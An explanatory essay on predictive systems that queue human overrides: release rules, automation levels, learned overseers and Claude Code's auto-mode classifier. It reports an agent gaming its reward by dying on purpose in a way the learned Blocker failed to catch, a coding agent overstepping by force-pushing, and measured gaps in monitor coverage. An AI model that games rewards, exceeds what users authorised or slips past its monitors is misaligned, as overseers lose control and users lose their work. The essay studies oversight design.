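# Who decides when a predictive system prepares human overrides in advance

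## What a pre-staged override is

A pre-staged override is an intervention that a predictive model drafts and queues before a person asks for it. The model does this when it forecasts that a machine is about to do harm, or that the machine's human supervisor will soon want to step in. The reviewer is the person who can then approve, veto or ignore the intervention. Designers have to decide in advance what happens if the reviewer ignores it. In some systems it lapses, and in others it runs when a timer runs out.

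Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes one of the older examples, a combat aircraft system that predicts when the plane is about to hit the ground and warns the pilot to pull up. The pilot keeps control by pulling up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the escape manoeuvre. Developers now want similar protection for software agents, programs built on large language models that carry out long tasks on their own, editing files or moving money as they go. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every step when agents work through long, complex chains of actions. Preparing the intervention in advance is one way to keep a person involved, though designs differ a good deal in how much that person still decides.

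### Predict, draft, queue, release

A model predicts from the machine's behavior so far that a harmful event is coming. Software then drafts a response, such as a command to stop or change course, and queues it. The queued response is complete and needs only a signal to run. That signal, called the release, can come from the reviewer, a timer or the software itself.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system on airliners takes only the first two steps. It predicts a mid-air collision and issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots have 5 seconds to begin following. Inagaki notes that the system cannot move the aircraft, and that pilots may disregard it when they are sure it is wrong. It drafts a manoeuvre but does not queue it. The ground-collision system in the combat aircraft is a pre-staged override because it has the manoeuvre ready to fly.

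A system can predict well and still draft a poor response. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined guardrails, programs that check an agent's actions before they run, in this case by forecasting the consequences. Some of the safety gains remained when the forecasts were corrupt, and agents still broke safety rules after forecasts that had passed a check. A model's forecasting accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the response on a reviewer's screen is right.

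### Stopping a machine and starting something irreversible

Some queued items stop a machine, such as by halting an agent or braking a car. Others start actions that nobody can reverse, such as firing an interceptor missile or approving a target for attack. The same software could prepare either kind, but a mistaken release does far more harm in the second case, and so does a reviewer's inattention if silence counts as approval.

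In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) advised that a process should shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. She added that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her counterexample to automatic shutdown was an aircraft in the air, which somebody has to stabilise because switching it off is no remedy. A stop can also be disruptive without being dangerous. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that organisations have a reason to cut back on oversight if every held action stalls everything else, and recommends suspending only the work that depends on the held action.

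Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs and deletion into a recycle bin wherever possible. Launching an interceptor can't be made reversible in this way.

### Three release rules

A release rule determines what happens to a queued intervention if the reviewer does nothing. Under a consent rule, nothing runs unless the reviewer approves it. Under a veto rule, the intervention runs unless the reviewer stops it before a deadline. Under automatic release, it runs at once, and the reviewer can only interrupt or reverse it. That power may be useless if the action is irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, classifies a request that arrives after an irreversible act as notification rather than control.

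The same system can operate under more than one rule. Inagaki describes two modes of Aegis, a naval air-defence system. In one, weapon delivery is automatic except that an operator must press the fire button. In the other, the ship's defences act without an operator, who might not finish the required actions in time.

Public debate mostly uses different terms. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, gives the usual definitions: a "human in the loop" is directly involved in a process, and a "human on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself. The phrases have moved between fields, which adds to the confusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises force, and to machine learning, where human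 responses become training data.

A consent rule puts the reviewer "in the loop". A veto rule and automatic release can both be described as "on the loop", so the phrase covers an operator with ten minutes to object as well as one who can do little more than watch. *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons, defined on-the-loop weapons as those whose operator can override them, but counted some of them as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

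### The 1978 scale

Engineers had a finer scale decades earlier, the ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). That study examined how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale became the standard reference for later designers, usually in a shortened form. The right-hand column below adds the release rules.

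| Level | What the computer does | Release rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None needed |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | None needed |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None needed |
| 4 | Suggests one option | None needed |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent rule |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto rule |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Automatic release |
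| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Automatic release, without sure notice |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Automatic release, without sure notice |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No human role |

Inagaki places the important boundary between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the human remains the final authority, but from level 6 on that may no longer hold, which breaks a common principle of human-centred design. He does not conclude that designers should always stay below the boundary. In 2001 he and two colleagues simulated part of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a ruptured steam generator tube, and compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The operators were simulated, so the results depend on the model's assumptions,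 but they show why a designer who cares about human authority might still choose a veto rule.

The shortened scale also dropped the requirement that the human have enough time to intervene. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to the original table, in which the level 6 computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". By 1992, Sheridan's own condensed version referred to "a restricted time to veto", which any interval satisfies, even one too short to use. Johnson and colleagues also observe that the original table's list of human and computer functions includes approving and starting an action, but not stopping one.

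They also object that the scale describes only one choice by one person, which matters for anyone who supervises many machines. The original title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". A reviewer facing a stream of queued items might have a real veto over each one and still be unable to use it on most of them.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge was concerned with whether a person in the reviewer's position is still able to do what the release rules allow. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

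People are bad at the first job, monitoring. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second job, taking over, suffers because skills fade without use and because it takes time to build a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone who has to take over at once acts on minimal information.

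With a pre-staged override, the reviewer doesn't have to watch constantly, because the model does the monitoring and the reviewer only needs to pay attention when an item appears. Bainbridge recommended alarms for much the same reason, but then asked who notices when the alarm system itself stops working. Similarly, a reviewer who waits for queued items is badly placed to see a harmful action that the model missed.

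The items that do appear are also hard to review. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, and even that judgement has a weak basis if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Mitchell and colleagues extend her argument to AI agents, whose users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on developers' own accounts of their work, but people reviewing a long queue of items that are nearly all correct would probably stop paying close attention too.

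### One operator and 200 agents

In a hypothetical case, one operator oversees a company's 200 software agents. A model monitors every agent and predicts a damaging action, such as deleting live customer records, 3 seconds before it would happen. This interval is the lead time. Software drafts a "halt and roll back" command, which would stop the agent and restore the files it has changed to an earlier saved state. The operator's screen shows the agent, the predicted action, the drafted command and a countdown. The operator has less than 3 seconds to decide, because making the forecast, updating the screen and carrying out the halt all take time. The time left for the decision is the decision window.

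If the operator does nothing under a consent rule, the command lapses and the agent deletes the records. Under a veto rule, the command runs when the countdown ends. Under automatic release, it runs immediately, and the operator can later restart the agent and reinstate its changes if the system kept a copy.

Much of the technology for pre-staged overrides already exists. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that predicts where each action an agent proposes will lead, then passes, holds or blocks it. This takes 25 milliseconds on average, less than one per cent of the 3 seconds in the example. Fixed thresholds determine the outcome, so reviewers would see held actions only if the company running the agents chose to send them. *ProbGuard* (2025) also intervenes before a predicted violation, and was tested on automated driving and embodied agents.

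The drafted command on the screen both halts the agent and rolls back its files. Halting is easy to reverse, but a rollback may discard hours of good work, so an operator might well want to halt the agent without rolling back its files.

### Who decides

Suppose the countdown ends under the veto rule, and the software halts an agent and rolls back its work. The records then turn out to be test data that the agent was right to delete. Asking who decided this combines four questions: who set the rule, who selected this action, who could have stopped it, and who is accountable for it.

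Whoever configured the system chose, perhaps months earlier, how confident the model must be before it queues an item, how long the countdown lasts and what happens if the operator does not respond. This is prior authorisation, human approval in advance for a whole class of actions. It may be the largest human contribution to the outcome, and the operator on duty may have had no part in it. The Singapore Consensus would let developers relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so these settings can change without any change in the operator's job title.

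The model and the drafting software selected the action by picking one agent out of 200 and putting one command on the screen. Johnson and colleagues raise the same issue about computers that only list options. If the computer filters the list and the person has no other way of knowing what was possible, it is unclear whether the person or the computer holds the power.

To stop the command, the operator needed more than a working veto button. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervening requires both understanding that something needs doing and having the causal influence to do it. An operator who cannot tell test data from live data within the decision window lacks that understanding. Even one who can may be swayed by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to fail to act when it makes none, despite evidence to the contrary.

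The operator is the obvious person to hold responsible for the result, because the log will show that they had a chance to object and did not. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning, from a legal analysis of the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. Gaube and colleagues also warn of designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. Meaningful human control requires humans to have enough knowledge, time and power over a system for its actions to count as under their control. The operator in the example had the power to veto, but the log would not show whether they had enough knowledge or time.

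## How a model predicts an intervention

In the example of the 200 agents, the model predicts that an agent is about to delete live records, and events can show whether it was right. A developer could also train a model to predict whether the operator would press stop on seeing what the agent was about to do. The correct answer then depends on the operator, so checking it means asking them or watching what they do.

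A forecast of a hazard and a forecast of the reviewer's response often agree, because people usually stop things that look dangerous. They differ when the reviewer overlooks a danger or steps in for another reason, such as disliking the brand of toothpaste a shopping agent has picked. A hazard forecast leaves open what to do about the hazard, while a forecast of the reviewer's response can serve as a reason to act without the reviewer.

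The ground-collision system and DreamGuard both forecast hazards. Models that forecast the person's response mostly learn from records of past interventions, though brain and muscle signals can also be used over very short intervals. Some systems forecast both the hazard and the response. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained one network to predict where a move would take an agent in a simple grid world, and another to predict whether a human overseer would block the move.

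### Training a replacement for the overseer

Much of the later work on predicting interventions builds on *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). It covers reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Such an agent has no reason to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, so they put a person between the agent and its environment.

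The formal scheme treats the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At each step, a human overseer sees the current state *s* and the agent's proposed action *a*. If the overseer judges *a* catastrophic in *s*, they send a safe action *a*\* to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty *r*\* in place of its normal reward. Otherwise the agent's action goes through. A catastrophic action is one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, so nobody has to write a rule for it.

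Software records every pair and whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker then learns from these records to predict whether the person would block a new pair. Once the Blocker performs well on examples held back from training, it permanently replaces the person.

Two of the researchers acted as the overseer for three Atari games, which they slowed down so that they could react. This phase lasted about 4.5 hours. The games then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker overseeing them. In Pong, the human overseer had needed 0.8 seconds on average to judge each observation, so no person could have reviewed every decision at full speed.

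The Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pair, and the researchers had to choose how high it must be to trigger a block. They cared more about missed catastrophes than about needless blocks, so they started with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. The final threshold therefore depended partly on how much blocking still allowed the agent to learn, which the overseer's decisions had not determined.

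In the experiments, the Blocker learned to predict when a person would intervene, but not what the agent should do instead of the blocked action. The researchers had decided that beforehand, either specifying a safe action by hand or making the agent choose again. In the full scheme, the Blocker also learns to imitate the overseer's replacement actions.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed to recognise danger but did not need any skill at the game. In Pong, a catastrophe was the paddle coming near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. In both games the supervised agent played well and had no catastrophes, whereas agents without oversight had more than 10,000. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level. The scheme cut those deaths fiftyfold, from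 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not reach the goal of zero.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with penalties for catastrophes but no blocking, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers turned off learning and made it always take its top-ranked action. They concluded that once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it rarely experienced one and so forgot what it had learned. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

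The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. That is encouraging, but the zone is a fixed strip of the screen, so the overseer's rule was about as simple as a rule could be.

### When the agent changes and the labels stop

With the first Road Runner Blocker, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they were almost as common as for an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned that dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it.

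This is distribution shift, in which a model faces cases that differ systematically from its training examples. Some shift is unavoidable here because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. The rewards made the shift worse, because any fatal move that the Blocker failed to recognise could earn the agent points, so the agent learned to repeat it. A person watching would very probably have seen what was happening in the corner, but the human overseer was no longer there to correct the Blocker's wrong predictions of when they would intervene.

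Some of the Blocker's mistakes came from errors in the labels. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained theBlocker, which reduced deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They found the errors partly by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. The successful Blocker therefore imitated what the overseers decided on reflection, which was not always what they had done while watching the game.

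After the overseer retires, nobody produces new labels. The log fills with the Blocker's decisions, which add no new information about what the person would do. In Road Runner, the problem was visible as a rising death count. A company that replaced its reviewers in the same way might have no equivalent count, particularly if the harm took months to appear.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight, or whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. The second option needs a detector that never overlooks a new kind of catastrophe. In some environments the software could require a person's consent for unfamiliar actions only, blocking each one and sending it to a person to judge later, so that nobody has to be on standby.

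Bringing people back is expensive, and it becomes more so as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they put the figure at a year or more.

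A hazard model can reduce the amount of human labelling needed. Prakash and colleagues used theirs to steer an agent on a tiny simulated island while a person labelled its moves. A Blocker trained on 1,000 of these moves matched the human on 89% of test decisions, compared with 78% when an ordinary learning agent supplied the moves. The Blocker missed none of the dangerous moves in the test, but the agent it supervised still ended up in the water 22 times during training, perhaps because the agent's later moves differed from those in the test. With only four possible moves, the task was far simpler than anything a company would want to supervise.

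### Showing the forecast to the supervisor

Another approach shows the forecast to a person, who decides whether to intervene. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) had people supervise a simulated car while it learned to drive. A line of dots on the screen showed where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its current action. If the dots ran into another vehicle or off the road, the supervisor could take over with a game controller.

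A simple model of the car's motion, which assumed that all other traffic was standing still, worked almost as well for forecasting as running the full simulator ahead. In tests with a software expert in place of the human, agents trained with the simple model's forecasts completed 78% of their drives, compared with 81% for those trained with the simulator's forecasts.

So far, the system predicts the hazard and the person responds. Cai and colleagues then use the same forecast to extend that response to predicted states. When the supervisor takes over, the software records that they preferred their own action to the car's. Cai and colleagues assume the supervisor would have had the same preference in each of the next *L* predicted states, so the software adds those assumed preferences to the training data. The supervisor never acts in those states, and the takeover usually keeps the car from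 reaching them.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound that shows what this assumption costs. Under certain conditions, the gap between the human's performance and the agent's is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the error left over from training, δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits, and δ_pref measures how far the assumed choices differ from what the person would choose. A larger *L* adds more of the dangerous states ahead to the preference data, which lowers δ_dist. It also raises δ_pref, because a turn of the wheel that is right at one moment may be wrong the next. In the driving task, the agent learned best with *L* at four steps, where one human choice stands in for those over the next 0.4 seconds. It did worse with much longer horizons.

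Within that limit, the method worked well. With real people supervising, the trained agent completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. People controlled the car for 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps, while the other methods with a supervisor required 3,200 to 6,900. All the driving was simulated, and the method assumes the supervisor always knows the right correction.

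### Predicting when a web user will step in

Almost anyone would correct a system that was driving off the road. Ordinary office and shopping tasks depend more on personal preference, so a person's response is harder to predict. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people did web tasks with a browser agent. The dataset, CowCorpus, marks each point where a person paused the agent or took over.

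Guo and colleagues define the prediction task as estimating, at each step *t*,

p(y = 1 | o, â, τ)

where *y* is 1 if the person intervenes, *o* is the current web page, *â* is the action the agent proposes, and τ is everything that has happened in the session so far. Nothing in the definition refers to harm. People did intervene to correct errors, but they also took over when a page was too awkward for the agent, or when it was heading for something they didn't want. Participants often had not specified a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent go against it. A model looking for that preference in their earlier instructions would not find it there.

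People also supervised in different ways. Some hardly ever intervened, and some stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Others passed control back and forth with the agent, either frequently or in short, early corrections. Guo and colleagues trained a general model, then versions for particular styles, leaving out the hands-off users because they supplied no interventions to learn from. For the users who stepped in late and kept control, the training and test data contained only 11 interventions in 131 steps. A model trained on the decisions of a more active group predicted these users' behaviour better than one trained on their own decisions.

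The best general model classified 85.3% of steps correctly. Always predicting "no intervention" gives the same accuracy, because people intervened at only about one step in seven. Guo and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. The best model's F1 score on interventions was 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step. The paper's headline improvement of 61 to 63% is the percentage-point gain in step accuracy over the same models before training, and always predicting no intervention would have produced a similar gain. The test set contained only about 37 interventions, and newer models may do better, but these scores are far too low to justify acting in a user's place.

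The model's predictions may still be good enough for deciding when to ask the user. Guo and colleagues built the model into a browser extension that prompts the user only when an intervention seems likely. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent, though only four of the sixteen had used both. The ratings show that people liked working this way, but not how often the extension failed to prompt a user who would have wanted to step in.

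### Auto mode

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most of these prompts. It evaluates actions before they run, acting as "a substitute for a human approver".

Users accepted 93% of the prompts, often without paying close attention. A model that predicted their clicks perfectly would approve nearly everything, including some actions users would have refused if they had read the prompt properly. Anthropic instead gave a language model written instructions to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it. The second judgement is still about the user, but it concerns what they agreed to, which may differ from what they would click.

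The classifier does not check when the agent reads or searches files. It also skips edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. It does check shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results that the agent's tools return. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

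The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, and missed blocks on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

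| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage receives only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release those but cannot catch any the filter missed. It removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate, since 9 misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test omits overeager actions that an employee approved and nobody later flagged.

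When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The user decides only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A block is therefore an intervention under automatic release, and the user may never have to consider it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user did not mention overwriting anything, but the classifier took the request as permission. It similarly treated one earlier approval as covering later actions of the same sort.

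The classifier is already instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording and found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Better wording probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a user who asks for a clean-up may never have thought about force-pushing, and then the conversation contains no decision for the classifier to find. A careful human approver would ask the user, but the classifier has to either treat the general request as permission for the specific act or block the act. If it always blocks in such cases, it will stop a lot of ordinary work.

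*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose the requests for their ambiguity and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. The result suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how precisely users say what they want.

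Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default since 14 August. The company made the change after a study in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

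### Controllers who refused their own solutions

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst came close to testing how air traffic controllers would respond to a model that predicted their decisions perfectly, without building a predictive model. In the experiment, described in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland first resolved simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. About two weeks later they worked through the same conflicts again with advice from what they believed was an automated system. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints, and no controller reported recognising a replay.

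The controllers refused their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases, or 25%. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the count as 61. They refused their colleagues' solutions 43% of the time, so matching the individual helped. They also answered faster when the advice was their own, averaging 4.9 seconds rather than 5.9.

The experiment used both a consent rule and a veto rule, each with a limit of 15 seconds. The researchers found no difference between the two and combined the results. Controllers usually answered within 5 or 6 seconds and seldom let the time run out, so the rule for what happens when a controller doesn't answer rarely applied.

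The controllers may have refused the advice for several reasons. The researchers had told them that it would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for their own. The controllers may also have learned something between the sessions, or disliked taking advice from a machine. Some of the "own" solutions were also not exact replays. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, mentions that the first study had mixed exact copies with averages of a controller's repeated solutions.

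The follow-up looked at whether controllers are consistent. Fourteen Swedish controllers and trainees each solved one disguised conflict four times. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions of consistency, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin's later analysis of all the studies also found that controllers were consistent in broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but inconsistent in details, such as turning left or right and by how many degrees. Their stated preferences did not always match their behaviour. Seven of the 14 consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, yet when the researchers later asked for their preferred solution to that conflict, nobody chose this arrangement and four chose the reverse.

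Accepting advice was an unreliable sign of agreement. In the first study, controllers accepted more advice in heavy traffic. The researchers suggest that the controllers may have had less time to evaluate it. In the follow-up, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, but some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Nine trainees accepted 77.8% of the advice that matched their own style and 66.7% of the rest, but with only 36 suggestions, this difference is inconclusive.

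The samples are small, and only the first study has a substantial number of refusals, but the results are still a serious problem for the idea that a good enough prediction of a choice can replace the choice. A quarter of the time, a model that perfectly reproduced each controller's earlier solution would have queued something the same controller rejected. Neither answer was necessarily a mistake, since a conflict usually has several safe solutions and people may reasonably prefer different ones on different days. A predicted response is much less likely to differ from the real one when nearly everyone would stop the action, as with a car about to leave the road.

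Most pre-staged overrides contain both kinds of decision. If an operator halts every agent that threatens live data, the halt may be easy to predict, but it may be much harder to predict how many hours of the agent's work the operator will roll back.

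## Thresholds and what happens when nobody answers

Two settings, the threshold and the release rule, can determine most outcomes before the reviewer's shift begins. The threshold is the probability of harm at which the software queues a command.

Suppose the 200 agents take 10,000 actions in a day, and 100 of these exceed the threshold. Nobody looks at the other 9,900. If the reviewer answers 60 of the 100 in time, the release rule settles the remaining 40, so the reviewer has decided 60 of the 10,000 actions. Nearly all of the 9,900 are probably harmless, but the reviewer has no chance to notice any that aren't.

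### How sure the model has to be

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that harm is coming, C_false the cost of intervening needlessly, and C_miss the cost of failing to intervene when harm was coming. Intervening costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, since it is a mistake only when no harm was coming. Doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Intervening is therefore the cheaper choice when

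(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If failing to halt an agent is 20 times as bad as halting it needlessly, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%. For an irreversible strike, *p* is the probability that the target is legitimate. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed opportunity, the threshold is 20/21, or just over 95%.

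A low threshold produces many false alarms, including about 19 in 20 of the items that only just pass the 5% mark. The system is still working as intended, because a needless halt does little harm, but a reviewer who has dismissed 19 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the twentieth alarm even if it is real.

The formula also holds only if the drafted response always works. If a halt prevents the harm in only a fraction *q* of cases, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + q × C_miss). With *q* at one half, the threshold for the halt with the low C_false rises from about 5% to about 9%.

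A model whose probabilities are wrong is a more serious problem. Suppose it gives each target in a set of possible strikes a 96% chance of being legitimate, but only 80% of them are. The threshold allows all of these strikes, although the average loss from each is 4 units (0.2 × 20), compared with 0.8 for holding fire. Checking for this kind of error requires known outcomes, and it takes well over a hundred to distinguish reliably between forecasts that are right 95% of the time and those that are right 90%. Few organisations will have that many for a rare and irreversible action.

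The "halt and roll back" command from the earlier example needs two thresholds. If discarding a day of good work is as bad as losing the records, rolling back is worthwhile only above a probability of 50%, while halting is worthwhile above 5%. A system that does both at 5% will throw away a lot of good work. Designers could separate the two steps, since a halted agent can do no further damage and the rollback can wait until the operator has time to look.

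Timing complicates the choice further, because evidence usually improves as the event gets closer. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would step in only for exceptions. They gave four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a simulated incident in which one aircraft's radio failed. Early on, the group didn't know where the aircraft was heading, so any intervention would have restricted many other flights on little evidence. Waiting would have provided the evidence but left little time to use it. The group considered several interventions but didn't agree on any of them.

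According to Dekker and Woods, an automatic alert doesn't solve this problem because it moves the choice between early and late into the software, where designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. They recommend that the software continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the person can start looking into a problem before any alarm. The study was small and exploratory and had no time limit, but a designer of any system with a countdown has to make the same choice.

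### What silence does under each rule

Suppose a system queues 100 items, of which 90 should run and 10 should not. The reviewer answers 60% of them in time, always correctly. Suppose also that nobody interrupts an automatic release in time. In the table, the less serious mistake counts as 1 and the more serious one as 20.

| Release rule | Good items lost | Bad items run | Total cost if the items are cheap halts | Total cost if the items are strikes |
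|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | 36 | 0 | 720 | 36 |
| Veto rule | 0 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Automatic release | 0 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

The consent rule loses 40% of the good items, while the veto rule lets through 40% of the bad ones. The veto rule is far better for halts that do little harm, and the consent rule is better for strikes.

The choice between them follows the same formula as the threshold. A veto rule has a lower cost than a consent rule when the share of good items in the queue is greater than C_false / (C_false + C_miss). Here the share is 90%, which is above the 5% needed for halts but below the 95% needed for strikes, so the veto rule is better for halts and the consent rule is better for strikes. A faster reviewer, who answered 95% of items for example, would reduce the cost of both rules without changing which one is better.

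If the probabilities are accurate and the software queues only items above the correct threshold, running unanswered items always gives better results on average than letting them lapse. A consent rule therefore needs some other justification. The designers may doubt the model's probabilities, or they may want the software to queue less certain items so that a person can check them. They may also think that a person should make certain decisions even if the results are worse on average, as many people think about decisions to kill.

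The calculation optimistically treats unanswered items as typical of the queue. Reviewers are most likely to miss items when many arrive at once. If a fault in the model has caused the surge, many of those items will be wrong, and the veto rule will let through more than 40% of the wrong ones.

### Defaults also affect people who answer

The calculation also assumes that the release rule does not affect reviewers who answer. Research on defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing, gives reason to doubt this. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version of a choice, where doing nothing meant yes, with an opt-in version, where doing nothing meant no. For yes-or-no choices, the opt-out version raised the share who ended up with yes by an average of 27 percentage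 points.

The effect varied widely. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and negative in two. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A drafted command with a countdown could easily look like both, since the software has already selected it and will run it unless somebody objects.

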